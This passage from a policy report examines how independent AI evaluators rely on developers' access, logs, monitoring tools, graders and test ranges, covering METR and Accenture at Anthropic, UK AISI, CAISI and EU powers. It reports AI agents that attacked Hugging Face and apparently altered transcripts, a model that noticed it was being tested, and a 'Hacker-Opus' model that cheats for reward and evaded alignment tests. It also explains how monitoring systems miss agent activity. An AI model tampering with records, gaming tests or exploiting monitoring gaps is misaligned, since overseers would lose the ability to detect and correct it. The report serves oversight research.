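The Code offers some protection against selection. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. But if a model misbehaved in 5% of runs, five random samples would include an example only about 23% of the time, compared with more than 99% for 100 samples. The developer also draws the samples and initially decides which evaluations are relevant, so the AI Office would do better to request the full list of tests and choose the runs itself.

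## METR and Accenture as evaluators inside Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for records instead of waiting for the company to send them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun working with access close to an employee's, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* traces the practice to a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI were the second case.

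### What METR can see and publish

The new team has six members. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

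Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to the assessment. They could matter quite a lot, because a new architecture might give a model more control over its written reasoning, or let it reason in a form people can't read, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss more. METR could still test for this, but knowing what had changed would make it easier to choose the tests. Because customer data is also excluded, METR will probably have to rely on Anthropic's account of how Claude behaves with customers.

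Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's March review of the Opus 4.6 report, which Anthropic had the right to block entirely.

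A redaction within the agreed categories could still remove something important. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that companies could redact commercially sensitive information, and Anthropic counts details of computing power and training as such information. METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report relied partly on estimates of computing power. METR has the right to comment, so it can at least tell readers if a redaction hides evidence its conclusion depends on.

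METR is the only evaluator with this much access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
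| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

SecureBio is at the first level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's approval at this level is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own policy, which gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable findings, unless Anthropic uses it only to protect confidential information. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company during the review.

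### The dispute over control of publication

Anthropic's terms for METR followed a dispute over editorial control. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. According to the report, carried by The Indian Express, the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

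Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said it had told familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

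These replies don't really contradict the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval rights over some evaluators, and a company that decides what counts as confidential can control a good deal through redaction. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. It therefore matters who defines the categories of confidential information, and whether they do so before anyone knows the findings. Anthropic's agreement with METR fixes the categories beforehand, whereas OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack.

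### Accenture's conflict of interest

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, before it had settled terms with METR. Faculty, the AI company that Accenture bought this year, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will attack models to find flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

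Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes it as saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". METR uses its own money. Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners before the evaluation deal, and Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI. If its evaluators find a serious flaw in Claude while its consultants are recommending Claude to a client, Accenture could lose sales as well as Anthropic's business.

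On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, one of which is that they have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. This would make Accenture depend less on Anthropic and more on the industry as a whole.

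Kalkar and colleagues compare such arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. No such fund exists yet, but Anthropic could reduce the problem in the meantime by committing to Accenture for a fixed term, so that Accenture couldn't lose the contract over an unfavourable report.

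David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic and other developers have also given METR model access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that evaluators and developers' employees share social circles and ideas about which risks matter.

If METR and Anthropic do think alike, they may overlook the same things, as the biologists in Wimsatt's example did. Accenture might help despite its conflict of interest, because its experience of how ordinary companies use AI could lead Faculty to write tests that neither METR nor Anthropic would have thought of. But this advantage would disappear if Faculty mostly ran tests that Anthropic had designed.

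### When the logs and search tools belong to the company

Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. METR's team is more independent financially than operationally, because Anthropic owns the logs, the internal search tools and the computers on which METR reads the results.

In return, the team can see things that outsiders can't. *Embedded Assessments* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at the start of one stage of training and in over 20% by the end. Someone who received only the finished model couldn't have seen when the change happened or looked for its cause. Other behaviour can appear during training and then become invisible because the model stops writing it down. Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of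 training episodes. METR had asked about this kind of pressure in its 2025 review, and an embedded evaluator could look for such errors itself.

But even a thorough search can find nothing if the tool is faulty. In the March pilot, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring system was missing some agents' activity because of how it classified that activity. METR called one such flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

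Classification errors can also corrupt the statistics that should reveal them. Suppose agents take a million actions and the system wrongly files 100,000 of them under a category it doesn't monitor. If it monitors 899,100 of the other 900,000, it will report coverage of 99.9%, although the true figure is 89.9%. OpenAI had a similar problem. It reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its reasoning monitors weren't running on the cyber evaluations from which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

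If METR and Anthropic's risk team both search the same logs with the same tool, their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in the logs or the tool. METR would judge the search results independently but depend entirely on Anthropic for what those results included.

### How METR could check Anthropic's tools

The most useful check would be for METR to run its own agents inside Anthropic's systems, have them perform harmless imitations of misbehaviour, and keep a private list of what they did. METR could then see whether each action appeared in the logs, whether the search tool found it, and whether a monitor flagged it. If METR staged 60 actions and the search tool found them all, METR could be about 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 5% of actions like those. METR would have to stage them in many parts of the company's systems, because a tool that works well on coding agents may not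 cover training runs at all.

*Embedded Assessments* warns that live tests can set off false alarms and suggests that developers label the evaluator's traffic so that staff can filter the alerts. Labelling is sensible for safety, but it could spoil the test if the monitoring system or its operators treat labelled traffic differently. METR could instead give the list of planted actions to one senior employee outside the monitoring team, who would step in only if an alert was about to disrupt real work. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar practice for testing forensic laboratories, where examiners don't know which of their cases are tests.

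Planted actions also test the whole process rather than one stage. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch over 80% of harmful behaviour in tests, but that it hasn't extensively evaluated the later stages, in which models summarise flagged cases and people review them. Suppose that monitoring covers 95% of agents' activity and flags 80% of the harmful actions it covers. If later filters keep 90% of those flags and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them, the process catches 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 62%, of harmful actions. METR could measure this overall rate directly by counting how many planted actions reviewers recognised.

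METR could also compare the logs with records from a different system. If Anthropic's servers show that internal agents generated 10 billion tokens in a week, and the saved transcripts contain 9.2 billion, someone should explain the missing 8%. The comparison would fail if agents had obtained computing power that Anthropic wasn't tracking, and METR has found that developers vary in how carefully they track computing power.

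Comparing different records is also a good way to detect tampering. In the Hugging Face case, a network log that the agents couldn't edit might have revealed which transcripts they had altered. METR argued in a post of 6 October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as critical security infrastructure, because the systems may start to cover up their misbehaviour.

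METR could test the search tool by writing its own simple program, running it on a random sample of the raw records, and comparing the results. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to let the records leave the building, but METR could run the program on site. METR would still have to establish that the raw records were complete, so it should also plant some actions and check that they appear in the records.

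Anthropic's alignment tests need a different check, one that shows whether they can detect a dangerous model. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in a model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, which seeks reward by cheating and was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Before relying on a clean result for a new model, METR could ask Anthropic to run each of its alignment tests on Hacker-Opus and other models with known faults. METR could also hide the models' identities from the people running the tests.

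These checks would take time that six people may not have. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that such a small team will use most of its capacity keeping up with the company's documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about the volume is plausible. The team will almost certainly need AI help with the reading, and the most convenient model will be Claude. The team would then face the problem METR and Redwood had with Sol, and it should plant some misbehaviour in the transcripts it gives Claude to read.

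Other METR staff could catch some of the team's mistakes. *Embedded Assessments* recommends regular reviews by colleagues who don't work at the developer, partly to stop evaluators from growing too close to the company. Anthropic's terms make this difficult, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. Letting two or three more people at METR read it, under the same confidentiality rules, would add little risk of leaks.

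### Employees as a check on the company's records

Planted actions reveal accidental faults fairly well. They are much less useful against a company that deliberately hides something, because it could keep a whole system out of the evaluators' view while every tool they can see passes the test. The company's employees are the people most likely to know about such a system. Evaluators can also ask them which logs they distrust and how they work around the gaps, since the documentation may not mention either.

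This works only if employees can speak freely. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Companies and evaluators were discussing at the time whether to have company employees watch the evaluators as they work, which could easily defeat the purpose of such interviews. *Embedded Assessments* notes that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Under its November agreement with Apollo, OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can speak to.

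Two former OpenAI employees have linked dismissals at the company to contact with evaluators, which OpenAI denies. Whether or not this is true, employees who believe it will be less willing to talk, and an evaluator may mistake their silence for a lack of problems. In their public letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliation. Evaluators could also routinely interview many people, choosing some at random, so that managers couldn't tell who had raised a concern.

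### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

Anthropic chose to admit METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, hardly changes this. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews, so it sets no rules about their tools. Anthropic could meet its pledge with METR, with Accenture, or perhaps with an evaluator to which it gives its lowest level of access.

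Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the law. One of its requirements is that they publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, a fee presumably doesn't violate financial independence, but regulators may have to decide whether a business partnership like Accenture's does.

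Neither the audit provisions quoted in *Embedded Assessments* nor Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the law mentions the auditor's instruments. An auditor could probably satisfy the rule on finances while relying entirely on the developer's logs and search tools. The competence requirement is more promising, because a competent auditor should test a record system before trusting it. Financial auditors don't simply accept a company's accounting software as proof of its sales. A developer could also promise in its published framework to let auditors plant test cases in its systems. If the law requires developers to follow their frameworks, auditors would then have to check whether the developer had kept that promise.

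Some other American measures come closer to addressing the tools evaluators use. California's voluntary scheme requires evaluators to document their methods. An Ohio bill would let the state withdraw the licence of an evaluator whose methods became obsolete. The FRONTIER AI Act, proposed in Congress, would require assessments every six months and call on CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

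Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to show that their methods work for the question at hand, and to disclose when no reliable method exists. They point out that American drug regulators already ask for data showing that a laboratory test suits its purpose, and that nuclear regulators compare computer predictions of reactor behaviour with experiments. An embedded evaluator could do the equivalent by publishing how many planted actions the developer's tools found and how many they missed.

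## Tests and tools that government institutes built themselves

METR has to check Anthropic's logs and search tools because it can't replace them with its own. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation built some of their own tests and tools, so developers can't change or withdraw those. Both agencies still depend on developers for closed models, and they often depend on each other.

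### Inspect, and who depends on it

UK AISI released Inspect, its framework for testing language models, as open-source software in May 2024. A test in Inspect combines a dataset of tasks, a solver that sets how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the results. The solver can give the model tools and let it act over many turns. The scorer can apply a fixed rule or use another model to grade the results, so a test run on this public framework can still depend on a developer's model.

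Developers and evaluators both depend on Inspect, UK AISI's software. Anthropic built Petri on it, and UK AISI used Petri for its sabotage tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on Inspect, which other governments also use.

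Depending on Inspect is fairly safe because its code is open. If UK AISI stopped maintaining it, METR could keep its copy and fix the bugs itself. The greater risk is that one bug could affect every evaluator that uses Inspect. If a bug cut off the end of long tool outputs, for example, UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo might all underestimate the same model, and a reader could mistake their matching results for independent confirmation.

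Comparing scores with those of evaluators who use other software can expose such faults. CAISI notes that its scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

Inspect also depends on people outside government. More than 240 people have contributed to its code, and its creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri. UK AISI's list of extensions includes two Meridian Labs packages, one that runs Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect and one that analyses transcripts. An evaluator could therefore choose a framework, an auditing tool and a transcript analysis tool that all reflect the same small group's ideas about how to test a model.

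### The Last Ones, a cyberattack in 32 steps

UK AISI's best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This requires exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the task.

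The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The model works in a simple ReAct scaffold with a standard set of hacking tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its score depends on how far it gets along the attack path. No grader judges how convincing the model's account of the attack is, so there is no risk of a developer's model giving a related model a higher score.

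In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three full successes made up 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18.

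In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for GPT-5.5, which completed the range in three of ten attempts, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed it in six. The checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of those about 18% of the time by chance. Cooling Tower is additional evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

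If it was, the change of checkpoint shows that UK AISI, even with its own range, could only test the models Anthropic supplied. It measured the first snapshot correctly, but Anthropic had a stronger one within weeks. Anyone who took the first result in April as the product's limit would have underestimated the product.

An objective score also depends on the range's design. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that completes 16 steps has therefore probably done less than half the work. The range also has a planted route to the data, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

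The security company SpecterOps helped UK AISI build its ranges. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page on which SpecterOps advertises similar ranges to other customers, quotes the institute's thanks for the company's "expertise in designing and building the cyber ranges". SpecterOps isn't testing a model of its own, so its conflict of interest is much smaller than a developer's would be. But if it sold similar ranges to AI developers for training, their models could learn its designers' habits and do better on UK AISI's ranges than on real networks. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

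### CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

Evaluators depend least on a developer when the model's weights are public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions, change the model during the test or cut off access.

| Part of the evaluation | Where it came from |
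|---|---|
| Scaffold | Inspect's ReAct agent, from UK AISI |
| Programming tests | PortBench, from CAISI, and SWE-bench Verified, from OpenAI |
| Cyber tests | CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from Arizona State University's challenges, and ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University |
| Science tests | FrontierScience, from OpenAI, and GPQA-Diamond, from New York University researchers |
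| Maths tests | CAISI's versions of competition problems, with a prompt from Z.ai |
| Graders | Programs for the programming tests, and unnamed models for FrontierScience and part of the safeguard tests |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

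CAISI's private programming test, PortBench, gave it a reason to doubt that claim. On SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can download, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, close to the 79% CAISI had measured for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, where models have to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 may have seen some of the public problems in training, or PortBench may test harder skills. In either case, an evaluator who used only the public test would have missed most of the gap.

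CAISI still used Z.ai's recommended settings and, on the maths tests, Z.ai's prompt, without which scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that it had set up the model correctly. This was a sensible use of a developer's results, because a large mismatch would have revealed a mistake in the installation, though not a mistake that both organisations had made.

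CAISI did not name the grader models, which is a bigger gap. A FrontierScience grader only has to decide whether a short answer is correct, while a grader for the safeguard tests has to judge whether a response fully complies with a dangerous request. If the graders came from OpenAI or Anthropic, they might score a partial refusal more leniently when it came from a model by the same developer than when it came from GLM-5.2. CAISI also measured how many relevant keywords each response contained. On biology, both measures suggested that GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker than those of the American models, but this agreement would be more convincing if CAISI had named the graders.

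CAISI depended much more on developers to test the American models. It accessed these models through cloud services and, for its capability tests, used versions with the external filters turned off. It did not remove the refusals trained into the models, so the American models' scores may be somewhat too low, and the gap between them and GLM-5.2 could be larger than CAISI measured.

### How CAISI combines its results

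CAISI turns each model's results into one ability score using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the scores so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed half the time.

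According to DeepSeek's own results, its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at eight months. A sceptic could say that CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI and might have picked tests that made the Chinese model look weak. CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also ran every model with the same scaffold and comparable token budgets, although a scaffold that suits one company's models may not suit another's.

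The single score also doesn't show which tests it came from. If developers train on a public benchmark, its tasks look easier and the models' estimated abilities rise. Private tests such as PortBench limit this effect, but they are a minority of the tests in the score.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combined UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

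The institutes published this evaluation a week after the model's release, before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone.

The report counts as one confirmation, even though two institutes put their names to it, because a mistake in the range that made an attack too easy would affect both institutes' conclusions. The range and ExploitBench both showed Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading American models. Each result gives the other some independent support, because different organisations built the two tests and they cover different parts of an attack.

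### Who ran the international joint tests

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024 and two larger exercises in 2025. Adan and colleagues studied them with a framework called PAAI, which covers who controls an evaluation (power), on what terms others can use its resources (access), whether those resources are good enough (adequacy), and whether the evaluator could carry on without anyone's approval (independence).

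The framework divides power into two kinds. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, funding and access to models. The researchers used the published reports to record which kind each institute had exercised.

| Recorded role across the three exercises | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Led all or part of every exercise and ran models each time | Singapore and the United Kingdom |
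| Led all or part of one exercise and ran models in it | Japan and the United States |
| Never led, but designed new parts and ran models at least once | Australia, France and South Korea |
| Ran models once but designed nothing | EU AI Office |
| Designed new parts once but never ran models | Kenya |
| Only translated, annotated and analysed | Canada |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's role grew between the two 2025 exercises, from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Canada, a much richer country, also has no recorded model runs, so poverty can't fully explain why some institutes have none.

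The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and the pilot report names only its three leaders. Kenya and Canada may also have chosen their roles, since a small institute could reasonably decide that its language experts were more useful than another set of servers.

### Independence from developers and from other institutes

An institute that doesn't depend on developers can still depend on another institute. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight models, so nobody needed a developer's permission. But Kenya worked only on the outputs that Singapore sent. The published records show no way for Kenyan staff to rerun the test if they suspected that a wrong setting had distorted the Kiswahili answers.

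Singapore has no model of its own in these tests, so relying on it carries less risk of a deliberately slanted result than relying on a developer, but the risk of a shared mistake is just as large. In the second 2025 exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model, and in most risk categories the disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Without reviewers who could read those languages, all the institutes could have published the same wrong scores.

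Kenya's annotators thus provided an important check on the graders but didn't control them. Adan and colleagues recommend that each member lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also want organisers to check automated graders separately in each language. The main obstacles for open-weight models are money and staff, while for closed models the developer would also have to agree to give more institutes access.

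### The European Commission's powers

A legal right to test a model could reduce an evaluator's reliance on a developer's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it run its own evaluation of a model if that information isn't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

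UK AISI has no comparable power over OpenAI or Anthropic and tests their unreleased models by agreement. Apollo has asked developers to provide activations voluntarily. The Commission's wording also seems broad enough to cover activations, though a developer could dispute that. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the European market, so the Commission would struggle to use these powers to get the early checkpoints that UK AISI receives.

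The Commission also needs tests and tools. Its AI Office ran cyber tests in one joint exercise but has no recorded role in designing any, a position that Adan and colleagues call execution without design. The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If those experts used the developer's scaffold and grader, the Commission would still rely on the developer's tools after it had compelled the developer to give access to the model.

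### What the institutes pay and what they still borrow

UK AISI spent two years building the software and systems around its tests. Besides Inspect, it needed a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to record and control calls to developers' models, and computers large enough to host open-weight models. It has published much of this work as a guide, which should save other institutes some time.

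Running a test can be cheap by comparison. Ten attempts at The Last Ones use at most a billion tokens, which would cost about $3,500 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price for output tokens, the most expensive kind. The strongest closed models cost considerably more. Experts' time is harder to buy. UK AISI has timed people on just over a third of the tasks in its separate suite of shorter cyber tests, and has few timings for the six longest tasks, which take 8 to 12 hours each. Three experts attempting all six would need roughly 140 to 220 hours in total.

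The tests also go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview completes all six of those tasks every time, even though UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Results under this limit understate what models can do, but without it models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. UK AISI had announced in May that it was developing harder ranges and adding active defences.

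Faster evaluations can also cover less. CAISI's broad report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model's release, while its assessment of Kimi K3 took one week and covered much less. A developer about to release a model may not wait three weeks, and it can offer tests that are ready to run.

No institute can build its own copy of a closed model, so institutes will depend on developers to voluntarily provide a snapshot and remove its filters unless the law requires them to. Replacing a developer's grader is much easier. CAISI already runs open-weight models on its own servers, so it could use one to regrade a sample of responses, have people settle disagreements between the graders, and name every grader it used.
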